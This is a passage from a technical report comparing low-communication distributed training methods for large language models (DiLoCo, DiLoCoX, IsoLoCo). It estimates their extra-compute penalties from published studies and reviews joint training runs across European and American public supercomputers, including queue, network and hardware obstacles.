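*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined a pipeline with DiLoCo to train a model with 107 billion parameters. The pipeline runs between GPUs inside each cluster, so no GPU has to hold the whole model, but each cluster still holds a full copy. Between clusters, the method works like DiLoCo, except that the clusters send the outer gradient over the whole of the next round, so each outer step uses the gradient from the round before. To shrink the gradient, the clusters approximate each matrix by the product of two thinner ones, round the numbers to 4 bits and use error feedback.

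The run used 160 GPUs and an artificial bandwidth limit of 1 gigabit a second. It lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million tokens. Qi and colleagues do not state how many tokens the model processed in total. The 4,000 steps contain only 32 outer steps at the initial setting of *H* = 125. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per weight, or 2.1 trillion for this model, which would take 18 years at the reported 3,728 tokens a second. The run shows that the software works at this size, but it is little evidence of how good a fully trained model would be.

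Even in this short run, the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data parallelism. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it means 35% higher perplexity. Compression seems to account for much of the gap, since removing it lowered the loss to 4.02, while removing the delayed update lowered it only to 4.15. The reported 357-fold speed-up is relative to data parallelism, which processed only about 10 tokens a second over the same 1-gigabit connection.

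### The approaches compared

The bandwidth figures below are for the two-site example with 14 billion parameters and assume that all communication between the sites overlaps with computation. The memory figures are for one copy of the model, without activations.

| Approach | Gigabits a second in each direction | Delay | Memory per site | Changes the training mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism over fast fibre | 36 | 21 ms round trip cost NVIDIA less than 4%, but packet loss makes delay costly | whole model, 224 GB | no |
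| DiLoCo with overlap, *H* = 100, 16 bits | 0.24 | hardly matters | whole model and outer optimiser, 336 GB | yes, infrequent and delayed exchanges |
| Pipeline across sites, with CrossPipe | 229 | 76 ms tolerable with more memory and a larger batch | half the model, 112 GB | no |
| Pipeline with Pluralis's compression | 2.3 | Pluralis accepted up to 80 ms | about half the model, 112 GB | yes, restricted layers |
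| DiLoCoX, *H* = 125, 4 bits and low rank | 0.02 | hardly matters | whole model, outer optimiser and error buffer, over 336 GB | yes, infrequent, delayed and compressed exchanges |

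## How much computing is lost compared with a single cluster?

In the two-site example, DiLoCo cut the time for 11 trillion tokens from 91 days to 47. This assumes the model learns as much from each token as it would in a single cluster. In most experiments it learns somewhat less, and the shortfall grows with the number of sites.

### Three losses and one formula

A joint run can lose computing power in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

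- Chips stand idle while the sites exchange data. This lowers utilisation.
- Sites fail, stop for maintenance or wait for each other. This lowers the share of time they spend running.
- The model learns less from the same computation because the replicas drift apart. The extra-compute factor measures this loss: it is how many times more computation a distributed run needs to reach the quality of a single-cluster run.

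Together they give

useful computation = sum over sites of (peak speed × time × utilisation × share of time running) ÷ extra-compute factor

The result is the computation a single cluster would have needed for an equally good model. Utilisation here means MFU, measured over a period that includes the time spent on exchanges. Each delay must count only once, either under utilisation or under the share of time spent running.

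Suppose the two sites train for 30 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and exchanges reduce MFU from 33% to 32.2%. Site A runs 95% of the time and site B 90%.

| Operations in 30 days | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| At peak speed | 10.3 × 10²³ | 10.3 × 10²³ |
| After utilisation | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| After time not running | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ |

Together, the sites would perform 6.1 × 10²³ operations. If distributed training needs 1.1 times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same result, the useful computation is 5.6 × 10²³ operations, or 1.7 times what site A would achieve alone.

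Utilisation doesn't measure the extra-compute factor. Lidin and colleagues report that the GPUs in the Covenant-72B run computed 94.5% of the time, but nobody knows how much less computation a single cluster would have needed. A method can also waste some computation and still finish much sooner. Thérien and colleagues estimate that training a model with 3.1 billion parameters on four servers joined at 10 gigabits a second would take 23 hours with DiLoCo and over 60 with data parallelism.

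Idle time is also the easiest loss to reduce, because a faster line or less frequent exchanges are enough. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, Llama 3 405B with *H* = 100 needs 34 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 324 for data parallelism. The extra-compute factor is harder to measure because it requires a matching run in a single cluster.

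### The 2025 scaling-law study

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of smaller training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Charles and colleagues fitted scaling laws for data parallelism and for DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each size and number of replicas. They then used the laws to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, for which tuning would have taken too much computing.

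All runs used *H* = 30 and about 20 training tokens per weight. Every method got the same number of tokens for a given model, and the replicas divided each batch between them, so the comparison is at equal computation. The table gives the loss for data parallelism and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it:

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
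| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo does better relative to data parallelism as the model grows. Charles and colleagues conclude that it "scales better than data-parallel training with model size". The fitted laws even imply that DiLoCo eventually overtakes data parallelism with any of these numbers of replicas:

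| | Fitted loss for *N* weights | Size at which DiLoCo would overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 × *N*^−0.0953 | |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 × *N*^−0.0969 | 2.5 billion |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 × *N*^−0.0992 | 4 billion |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 × *N*^−0.1018 | 10 billion |

The scaling laws' prediction held for two replicas but not for four. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas should have had a 0.4% lower loss than data parallelism, but their loss was 0.3% higher. This gap stayed about the same from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters instead of closing. The laws are also too imprecise to predict such small differences. For data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, they predict a loss of 2.02, but the actual loss was 2.09. The error is over 3%, about ten times the difference between the methods.

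The way settings were chosen for the two largest models adds more doubt. Charles and colleagues predicted DiLoCo's settings in two ways, from a separate law for each number of replicas and from one joint law, but only the first was possible for data parallelism. For DiLoCo with one replica at 10 billion parameters, the choice of method changed the loss from 2.103, which is worse than data parallelism, to 2.086, which is better. With two replicas, DiLoCo had a lower loss than data parallelism under both methods.

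*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, slightly overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that DiLoCo can outperform data parallelism in certain settings and suggests that DiLoCo may keep up as models grow. When each method used its best batch size, DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism only with one replica, which saves no communication, or with two. With four or eight replicas, it did worse at every model size tested.

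### Batch size

DiLoCo seems to compare better with data parallelism when the batch has to be large. Data parallelism's loss rises quickly above its best batch size, while DiLoCo's changes much less. For the model with 2.4 billion parameters, the fitted laws put DiLoCo's best batch size at about 2.5 times that of data parallelism when DiLoCo uses two replicas, and 3.5 times when it uses eight. Once the batch is large enough, data parallelism has a higher loss than DiLoCo with two or four replicas, and eventually a higher loss than DiLoCo with eight.

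Joint runs tend to have large batches because every site needs enough text per step to keep its chips busy. A fair comparison depends on what the project could do instead. If it could train for longer on a single cluster with a smaller batch, the tuned comparison in the table applies. If it has to finish within a few weeks and needs a large batch anyway, DiLoCo's penalty is smaller and may disappear.

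The theory is consistent with this. In Agarwala's analysis, using several workers adds noise when they divide a fixed batch, but adding workers always helps if each new worker has a batch as large as the others'.

### From loss to computation

A loss 1% higher may sound negligible, but the fitted law shows what it costs. Training takes about 6 operations per weight and token. With 20 tokens per weight, the total is *C* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*², so *N* grows with the square root of *C*. The loss under data parallelism then falls in proportion to *C*^−0.048, which gives

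extra-compute factor ≈ (DiLoCo's loss ÷ data parallelism's loss)²¹

A loss 1% higher therefore costs about 23% more computation. For the larger models in Thérien and colleagues' study, their own baselines give between 19% and 28%. Applied to the results of Charles and colleagues, the formula gives these factors:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
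| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | not tested |

Epoch AI concludes from the same study that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in computation. It refers to the tables of losses but does not show its calculation. The figure is easy to reproduce by comparing with one-replica DiLoCo, which did slightly better than data parallelism. Eight replicas then need 1.51 times the computation at 550 million parameters, 1.42 times at 1.3 billion and 1.35 times at 2.4 billion. The joint law, in which the loss is proportional to *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116 for *M* replicas, gives 1.63 at every size because the effect of *M* in it does not depend on *N*. A factor of 1.5 is therefore reasonable for small models and probably too high for models with several billion parameters.

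### Can the estimate stretch to 10,000 nodes?

Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of 6, which it calls naive. Both of its figures fit a factor equal to the number of nodes raised to the power of 0.195. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, so the 10,000-node estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond their data.

Later experiments went part of the way. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports losses for up to 128 replicas with *H* = 30, again at equal computation. The same conversion gives these factors relative to data parallelism:

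| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 2.6 | about 25 | not tested | 7.0 |

The rule works well at eight replicas but fails badly at 64. The larger factors are rough because the conversion extrapolates far beyond the range of the fitted law, but the penalty clearly grows faster than the rule implies.

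These runs are a harsh test because the smaller model's total batch was only 524,000 tokens, which left each of 128 replicas with two short texts per step. A larger model could use a larger batch and would probably lose less with the same number of replicas. Even so, giving each of 10,000 nodes a single 2,048-token text would make a batch of 20 million tokens, and most nodes would need far more than one text to run efficiently.

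A more detailed model comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) multiplies separate penalties for round length, compression and divergence between replicas. The penalty for round length multiplies efficiency by 1 − α × log₁₀(*H*), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At *H* = 50, that leaves about 91%. Compression reduces efficiency by another 1%, and divergence usually causes the largest loss. The overall penalty is a factor of 2.7 for 34 nodes and 6.6 for 625 nodes that average in groups. The second figure matches Epoch AI's figure for 10,000 nodes, which is 16 times as many.

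Rahman's model also rests on small experiments, with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Charles and colleagues found that the formula that best fitted their data was one in which the exponent of *N* rises steadily with the number of replicas. With enough replicas, that formula predicts that larger models perform worse than smaller ones, which is absurd. No existing formula is a sound basis for an estimate at 10,000 nodes. This matters less for a group of national supercomputers, which would have fewer than ten sites.

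### Why do the results disagree?

Even at eight replicas or fewer, published results range from a small gain to a severe loss. The table converts perplexities to losses and uses the same formula throughout:

| Experiment | Replicas | *H* | Data parallelism | DiLoCo | Extra-compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo, 150 million parameters | 8 | 500 | 2.728 | 2.709 | 0.87 |
| OpenDiLoCo, 150 million | 8 | 500 | 2.616 | 2.620 | 1.03 |
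| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | 2.353 | 2.376 | 1.22 |
| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 2.353 | 2.411 | 1.66 |
| Scaling-law study, 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.25 |
| Model-merging study, 178 million | 8 | 30 | 2.881 | 2.950 | 1.64 |
| SparseLoCo's comparison, 512 million | 8 | 50 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.5 |

The two results near parity with a single cluster come from the smallest models and the longest rounds, where DiLoCo should do worst. The baselines used for comparison and the length of training probably explain much of why they come so close.

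In both experiments, data parallelism used a batch eight times as large as one worker's. Jaghouar and colleagues took their settings from the original experiment instead of tuning them for this batch, which may have weakened the baseline and made DiLoCo look more efficient. When Charles and colleagues let data parallelism use its best batch size, they found a clear penalty for DiLoCo at eight replicas.

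OpenDiLoCo's smaller model also trained for a very long time, with eight workers processing about 370 billion tokens. That is about 2,500 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the scaling-law study. DiLoCo caught up with data parallelism only at the very end. Charles and colleagues also tested longer training, with up to 320 tokens per weight and up to four replicas, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Long training alone is therefore unlikely to explain why DiLoCo caught up.

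The measure of quality matters as well. For models with 15 billion parameters, Thérien and colleagues published both the loss and the average score on seven benchmarks:

| 15 billion parameters, *H* = 30 | Loss | Average score | Computation relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, Muon | 1.864 | 66.8% | 0.77 |
| Data parallelism, AdamW | 1.887 | 66.2% | 1.00 |
| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 1.906 | 65.7% | 1.23 |
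| MuLoCo, 16 replicas | 1.917 | 65.9% | 1.39 |

The models' benchmark scores differ by at most 1.1 points, but their losses imply a 1.8-fold difference in computation. MuLoCo scores higher than DiLoCo despite having a worse loss. Similar benchmark scores, which Google also reported for Decoupled DiLoCo, can therefore hide a sizeable waste of computation. The settings for these models came from smaller models, so better tuning might change the order.

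The studies also disagree on whether larger models reduce the penalty. Thérien and colleagues confirmed a steady improvement only with 16 replicas, where the loss was 5.3% higher than with data parallelism at 150 million parameters and 3.3% higher at 3.1 billion. With fewer replicas, the gap did not shrink consistently. They suspect that differences in tuning and training data, among other things, explain the disagreement, but they do not know the cause.

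### The cost of longer rounds

Most of the careful comparisons use *H* = 30, but slow lines call for longer rounds. For eight replicas of the 178-million-parameter model, the reported losses translate into these factors:

| Inner steps *H* | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| IsoLoCo | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

DiLoCo needs about 20% more computation when it synchronizes every 120 steps instead of every 30, and most of IsoLoCo's advantage is gone at 240 steps. For a very large model, Rahman's formula gives an increase of only about 3% when going from 30 to 100 steps.

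That gap reflects an open disagreement. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long rounds better, in tests with *H* up to 300. Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite when they raised *H* to 1,000. The longer rounds made little difference at 160 million parameters but did noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. These rounds were over three times as long as any in the earlier study, so both findings could be right. A project planning rounds of several hundred steps should test them first on a smaller model. It can also use the smaller model to choose the outer learning rate, because the best value depends on the number of replicas and on *H* but hardly on model size.

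### What is the right baseline?

One objection to the original DiLoCo experiment is that it does not measure efficiency at all. After 8,000 of their 64,000 steps each, its eight workers had together used as much computing as the single worker used in its entire run. At that point the model had barely recovered from a rise in perplexity that followed the restart, so the training curves offer no useful comparison at equal amounts of computing.

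In one run of the experiment, a single worker trained for eight times as many steps and reached a lower perplexity than DiLoCo (14.72 against 15.02). If the single worker's loss fell smoothly between its short and long runs, it would have reached 15.02 with about five times the computation of the short run. DiLoCo used eight times the computation of the short run, so its factor is about 1.5 instead of 0.87.

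The measured loss also depends on which optimiser the single cluster uses. Part of DiLoCo's strength comes from its outer step, which a single cluster could use too. In the model-merging study, IsoLoCo with eight replicas needed only 1.06 times the computation of data parallelism with AdamW, but 1.4 times that of IsoLoCo with one replica. A single cluster can also adopt Muon. At 3.1 billion parameters, data parallelism needed about 1.2 times as much computation with AdamW as with Muon.

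A group deciding whether to join other sites should compare the joint run with the best run it could do alone. A method that only matches ordinary AdamW still falls short of that standard.

### A range for two, four and eight sites

For models with one to ten billion parameters and *H* between 30 and about 100, the evidence supports these rough ranges relative to a well-tuned AdamW run in a single cluster:

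| Sites of equal size | Extra-compute factor | Worth as much as this many sites in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.05 to 1.25 | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.25 to 1.7 | 4.7 to 6.4 |

The lower ends of the ranges come from the largest models in the scaling-law study. The upper end for two sites allows for rounds of 100 steps, at which Streaming DiLoCo's loss at 4 billion parameters was 0.4% above data parallelism. For four sites, the upper end is based on OpenDiLoCo's 1.1-billion-parameter model at *H* = 125. For eight, it is based on the small models at *H* = 30 and Rahman's estimate of 1.67 for seven nodes. Rahman's model gives 1.26 for two nodes, well above any value in the direct comparisons.

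SparseLoCo's comparison gives a factor of 2.5, which is above the range for eight sites. It used a small model and somewhat longer rounds, and the neighbouring experiments give much lower figures, but it shows how badly an eight-site run could go with poor settings. The range for eight sites is also the least certain because no direct comparison using exactly eight replicas of plain DiLoCo goes beyond the 3.1 billion parameters that Thérien and colleagues tested. The factor of 1.23 for 16 replicas at 15 billion parameters suggests that large models may do better than the table indicates.

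In the two-site example, a factor of 1.1 would extend training from 47 days to about 52, still far less than the 91 days one site would need. The true factor could be somewhat higher, because the conversion assumes that some of the extra computation goes into a larger model. The model in the example has a fixed size, and after training on nearly 800 tokens per weight, it would gain less from more text.

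## What happened when public supercomputers were joined?

Two teams have each trained a single model across several public supercomputers and published their measurements. Both started from an existing 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the sites' weights without DiLoCo's outer momentum. Several larger projects have won computing grants and trained on single supercomputers, but none appears to have published a joint run.

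### LLaMA-2 on Leonardo and Karolina

In December 2023, a team led from the University of Turin connected Leonardo, in Bologna, with Karolina, a smaller machine in Ostrava, Czechia. *Cross-Facility Federated Learning* (Colonnelli, Birke and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and the team's software, XFFL. The team continued training Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which had been trained mostly on English text, using Italian text at Leonardo and Czech text at Karolina. Each site had about 8.4 billion tokens and kept them on site.

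A round went as follows:

1. A coordinating program on a cloud machine in Bologna logged in to both supercomputers and put a training job in each one's queue.
2. Each site trained its replica on its own text.
3. The program fetched the two trained models, each 13 GB in size.
4. The cloud machine averaged the weights, and the program sent the result back for the next round.

Every round is therefore a new job that has to queue. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate the length of a run as

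total time = sum over rounds of (longest queue + training time at any site, plus transfer and averaging)

so a long queue at one site delays all the others. The scheme only makes sense if each round trains for much longer than the jobs wait. The team measured the waits at Leonardo and estimated how long one site would need to train on all its text:

| Nodes (four GPUs each) | Wait in the queue | Loading the model and data | Estimated training time |
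|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 34 s | 774 hours |
| 32 | 2 s | 38 s | 49 hours |
| 64 | 222 s | 90 s | 25 hours |
| 128 | 438 s | 120 s | 14 hours |

Transfers took 217 seconds on average for Leonardo and 242 for Karolina, and averaging took 133 seconds. On 128 nodes, this adds about 16 minutes to a 14-hour round, or less than 2%. Colonnelli and colleagues conclude that the extra computing power fully makes up for the overhead.

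However, the estimated training times do not match the speeds published beside them. At the speed given for 128 nodes, 179 batches per second with 8,192 tokens in each, the Italian text would take about 1.6 hours, not 14. The same 16 minutes would then be 14% of the total time. The team published no loss or test scores for the joint model, so the experiment shows that the procedure works but not how good the resulting model was.

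EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, later gave the project 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 for use between November 2024 and November 2025. EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning* describes a plan to pre-train two models, LLaMA and Mixtral, on several large machines, but gives no results.

### Four American supercomputers

The largest joint run so far took place in the United States. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on four machines of the Department of Energy. Aurora and Polaris are at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Frontier is in Tennessee and Perlmutter is in California. The training data consisted of 3.3 million chemistry questions with answers, and each machine received a different kind of question:

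| | GPUs | Number of GPUs | Kind of question | Examples | Examples a second on 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Intel | 768 | chemical reactions | 1,926,000 | 2,100 |
| Frontier | AMD | 512 | descriptions of molecules | 121,000 | 1,000 |
| Perlmutter | Nvidia, 40 GB | 256 | names and formulas | 1,218,000 | 250 |
| Polaris | Nvidia, 40 GB | 252 | properties such as toxicity | 78,000 | 250 |

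The total of 1,788 GPUs counts each half of Aurora's and Frontier's double chips separately. Counting whole chips gives 1,148.

For the main experiment, the team reserved 64 nodes on each machine for the same hours. It had measured each machine's speed beforehand and set the number of inner steps so that a round would take about 40 minutes on each. After each round, a server at Argonne averaged the four models. Over eight rounds, the loss on test questions of all kinds fell from 1.39 to 0.37. One node of Polaris failed, so Polaris ran on the other 63.

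The run shows that Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips at three laboratories can train one model together. It doesn't measure how much computing the method wastes, because no single machine trained on all the data for comparison. The averaged model did better on the full test than any site's own model, which is unsurprising because each site had trained on only one kind of question.

The speeds also suggest that joining the machines added little computing power. Together they could process about 3,600 examples a second, only 1.7 times as many as Aurora's 64 nodes alone. Aurora has over 9,000 nodes, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number in use, so 128 of them would probably have been faster than the four machines combined. A joint run makes more sense when data cannot leave its site, the situation Li and colleagues had in mind, or when a project cannot get enough time on the fastest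 machine.

### Four ways of averaging under real queues

A second experiment used only two nodes per machine and no reservations, so every round at every site had to go through the normal queue. Li and colleagues compared four methods:

- FedAvg waits for all sites and then averages.
- FedAsync updates the shared model whenever a site delivers its result.
- FedBuff collects several results before it updates the shared model.
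- FedCompass gives faster sites more steps, so that results arrive at similar times.

Each method had 17,000 seconds, or 4.7 hours, and the sites completed 40 rounds of local training between them. The table gives the final loss, calculated for three of the methods from their published distance to FedCompass:

| | Final loss | Rounds by Polaris | Aurora | Frontier | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
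| FedCompass | 0.43 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| FedAvg | 0.45 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FedBuff | 0.50 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 10 |
| FedAsync | 0.54 | 11 | 6 | 14 | 9 |

FedAvg, which waits for the slowest site, beat both methods designed to avoid waiting. A likely reason is that some sites sent more updates than others, which pulls the shared model towards the data of the sites that report most often. Under FedBuff, Frontier held under 4% of the examples but delivered 17 of the 40 updates, while Aurora held 58% and delivered five. The imbalance matters less if all sites train on the same mixture of text, as they would in most pre-training runs.

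FedCompass and FedAvg differ by only 4.5%, and queues change from hour to hour, so a repeat could reverse their order. FedCompass accounts only for computing speed, and none of the four methods predicts how long a job will wait, which can matter more than how fast it runs.

### How far did BOOM get?

BOOM, the project behind the two-site example, planned to use DiLoCo itself. Training began on MareNostrum 5 alone, where the 14-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens in 21 days. Ciccone calls this phase a warm-up, but it was also meant as a single-cluster baseline to compare with DiLoCo.

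The warm-up used about 202,000 of the grant's 250,000 GPU-hours, so the joint run depended on new grants.

The team then tested DiLoCo, starting from a copy of the model saved after 1 trillion tokens. It divided the batch among several replicas, took 100 inner steps per round, adjusted the learning rate for the smaller batches and raised the outer momentum gradually. It also tried Streaming DiLoCo and 8-bit and 4-bit outer gradients. The replicas apparently all ran inside MareNostrum 5, so the tests covered the algorithm but not the connection between countries.

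Ciccone's slides still listed a joint run among the next steps, to be followed by an expansion to more machines. The final goal was a multilingual model trained on 11 trillion tokens by more than three European institutions. In the talk *LLMs pretraining*, Hugging Face engineer Mom (2025) describes a more gradual plan. The project would first release a small model to show that training across national machines is feasible, then gather computing time for a big one.

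The latest public trace of BOOM is a saved model on Hugging Face named "boom-warmup-13B", which Ciccone updated around April 2026. The name refers to the warm-up, and no result from a joint run seems to have followed. BOOM has therefore shown that an academic team can pre-train a model of this size on one public machine, but not yet across several.

### The grants for 27 and 32 billion parameters

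Much larger grants went to a project called EURO STACK, which planned to coordinate its training with a program named SYNNQ Pulse:

| | 27-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Leonardo | LUMI |
| Node-hours | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Start | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Period | three months | three months |
| Published result | none found | none found |

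With four GPUs per node, the Leonardo grant amounts to 2.4 million GPU-hours, nearly ten times BOOM's. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes the plan for using it. The program divides the text into portions of about 10 million tokens and gives one to each participating computer. Each computer goes through its portion five times and returns the trained model. A central service then checks the results, discards suspicious ones and averages the rest, giving late results less weight.

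The planned 2 to 5 GPU-hours for one portion is too short. Training 27 billion weights on 10 million tokens five times takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One of Leonardo's A100 GPUs would need 7 hours for this at peak speed, and about 22 hours at the 33% MFU that BOOM reached.

EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* contains nearly the same plan for the larger model, to be tested with the University of Turin. Each grant covers only one machine, and the period on Leonardo was due to end about when the one on LUMI began, so the grants gave the project hardly any chance to use both machines at once. Both descriptions state that the training proves the method to be scalable and efficient, but they are plans, and neither reports a trained model. They are evidence only that EuroHPC JU is willing to give large amounts of machine time to this kind of work.

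### Queues, reservations and time limits

In the queue records that Li and colleagues examined, jobs on 64 or more nodes of Polaris waited a median of over 100 hours. XFFL's job on 128 nodes of Leonardo waited 7 minutes. Waits vary so much that a joint run can't be planned without knowing the particular machines. If each of the eight 40-minute rounds on the American machines had waited 100 hours, the run would have spent over a month in the queue for about five hours of training.

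The American team avoided this by making reservations that guaranteed a number of nodes at a fixed time. It had to negotiate them with each facility's operators long in advance, and it concluded that this process does not scale. Smaller jobs start sooner, but the second experiment had only 56 GPUs in total and still faced unpredictable delays.

Another way to wait less is to run many rounds within one long job, but public machines also limit job length, usually to a maximum of 24 to 72 hours according to Ciccone. The two-site run of 47 days would need at least 16 jobs at each site under a 72-hour limit, or 47 under a 24-hour limit. Each site has to save the weights and optimiser states at the end of a job and load them at the start of the next. Loading took XFFL two minutes at most, so the main delay is the wait between jobs.

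The next table gives the share of time that sites would spend training if every job had to wait before it started. For two sites, it assumes that the queues are independent of each other:

| Wait before each job | One site, 24-hour jobs | One site, 72-hour jobs | Both sites at once, 24-hour jobs | Both sites at once, 72-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99% | 99.7% |
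| 10 hours | 71% | 88% | 50% | 77% |
| 100 hours | 19% | 42% | 4% | 18% |

If each job waits 100 hours in the queue and the sites can only train together, adding a second site makes the run slower. With 72-hour jobs, one site alone would train 42% of the time. Two sites would train together only 18% of the time, so they would get less done even at double speed. The site that starts first also uses up its grant while it waits for the other. A project can shorten the gaps by queueing its next job before the current one ends, where the site allows it. It can also use an asynchronous method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets either site keep training while the other waits.

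Maintenance causes further gaps. Ciccone says public machines have very low uptime because the systems are complex and their maintenance teams are too small. BOOM handles this with TorchFT, a program that lets a replica leave a run and return later. While it is away, the run continues with less computing power, and a site with a three-month grant may not get the lost days back.

Joint training needs grants that overlap in time, as well as jobs that do. Projects usually apply for each machine separately, but OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, obtained over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 together. It was the first AI project to receive this kind of access to several centres. Such an award removes the need to match separate grants, but each machine still has its own queue, and a project can still train different models on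 different machines rather than one model across them. OpenEuroLLM (2026) has built software for working on several clusters so that it does not depend on any single one, but it still reports difficulty securing enough computing time for its final models.

### Closed networks and separate logins

For security reasons, the compute nodes of public supercomputers generally have no internet connection. On some machines, the login nodes, where users submit jobs, don't have one either. A GPU in Barcelona therefore can't send its outer gradient directly to one in Bologna, as the servers in the INTELLECT-1 run could. Researchers also can't download software during a job, so they have to copy everything in beforehand.

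XFFL worked around this by transferring the model as a file. Its coordinating program connected to each site from outside, using the same kind of secure login a person would use, and fetched the weights once the job had finished. This needs no special permission, but it was slow. Moving 13 GB took 217 to 242 seconds, which is less than half a gigabit a second, even though the cloud machine was close to Leonardo.

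At that speed, the 28 GB in the two-site example would take 8 to 9 minutes to transfer in each direction. Sending the changes to a central machine and fetching the result would take longer than the nearly 16 minutes of computing in a round, so the GPUs would be idle more than half the time. With 4 bits per number, the two transfers would take about four minutes in total. Overlapping them with computation would require the job to keep running while an outside program exchanges files with it.

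The American team used Globus, a service that many research centres already have for moving data and starting jobs remotely. Globus limits the data sent with a job to 10 MB, so the team sent only instructions this way and moved the weights as separate files. These files went through data transfer nodes, servers that supercomputing centres set aside for external traffic. Large files moved much faster than small ones. For Aurora and Polaris, transfers were more than ten times as fast with a model of 13 billion parameters as with one of 125 million. Those two machines share a campus with the server. For the largest model, transfers to the fastest destination were nearly 200 MB a second faster than to the slowest. Speeds also varied with the time of day and network load.

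This method required engineering work at every site, so each additional site would add more. Each facility required a separate login and installation of the Globus software, and some facilities do not let users from other institutions start transfers or jobs from outside. The machines also use different queueing programs, and the usual tool for starting a training job on many nodes was missing, so the team had to build a replacement from several connected parts.

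Direct connections between compute nodes would be faster, but Ciccone sees no technical way to get them, so they would have to be negotiated with the administrators and managers of each centre. Even with permission, the standard communication software is poorly suited to the task. According to Mom, it was not designed for long-distance networks, is slowed by the encrypted tunnel it needs on the public internet, and usually has to restart the whole job when one node fails.

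### Different chips and different memory

The American run shows how much memory can affect training speed. Perlmutter has two versions of the same Nvidia chip, one with 40 GB of memory and one with 80 GB. On 64 nodes, the 80 GB version processed about 1,200 examples a second and the 40 GB version about 250.

The gap comes from how the GPUs store the model. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold all the weights, and the GPUs divide only the optimiser's records among themselves. GPUs with 40 GB have to divide the weights too, so each one must repeatedly collect the missing weights from the others during every step. The smaller memory also forces each GPU to work on fewer examples at once.

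The workaround is to give each machine the settings that suit it best and then match the length of the rounds. This requires speed tests on every machine before the run starts, and it doesn't make a slow machine faster. Polaris and the 40 GB part of Perlmutter together supplied only about a seventh of the combined speed in the American run, but each needed its own reservation, login and software. Before adding a site, a project should therefore measure how fast its own model trains there, because the number of GPUs is a poor predictor of what the site will contribute.

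### Joint training under one operator

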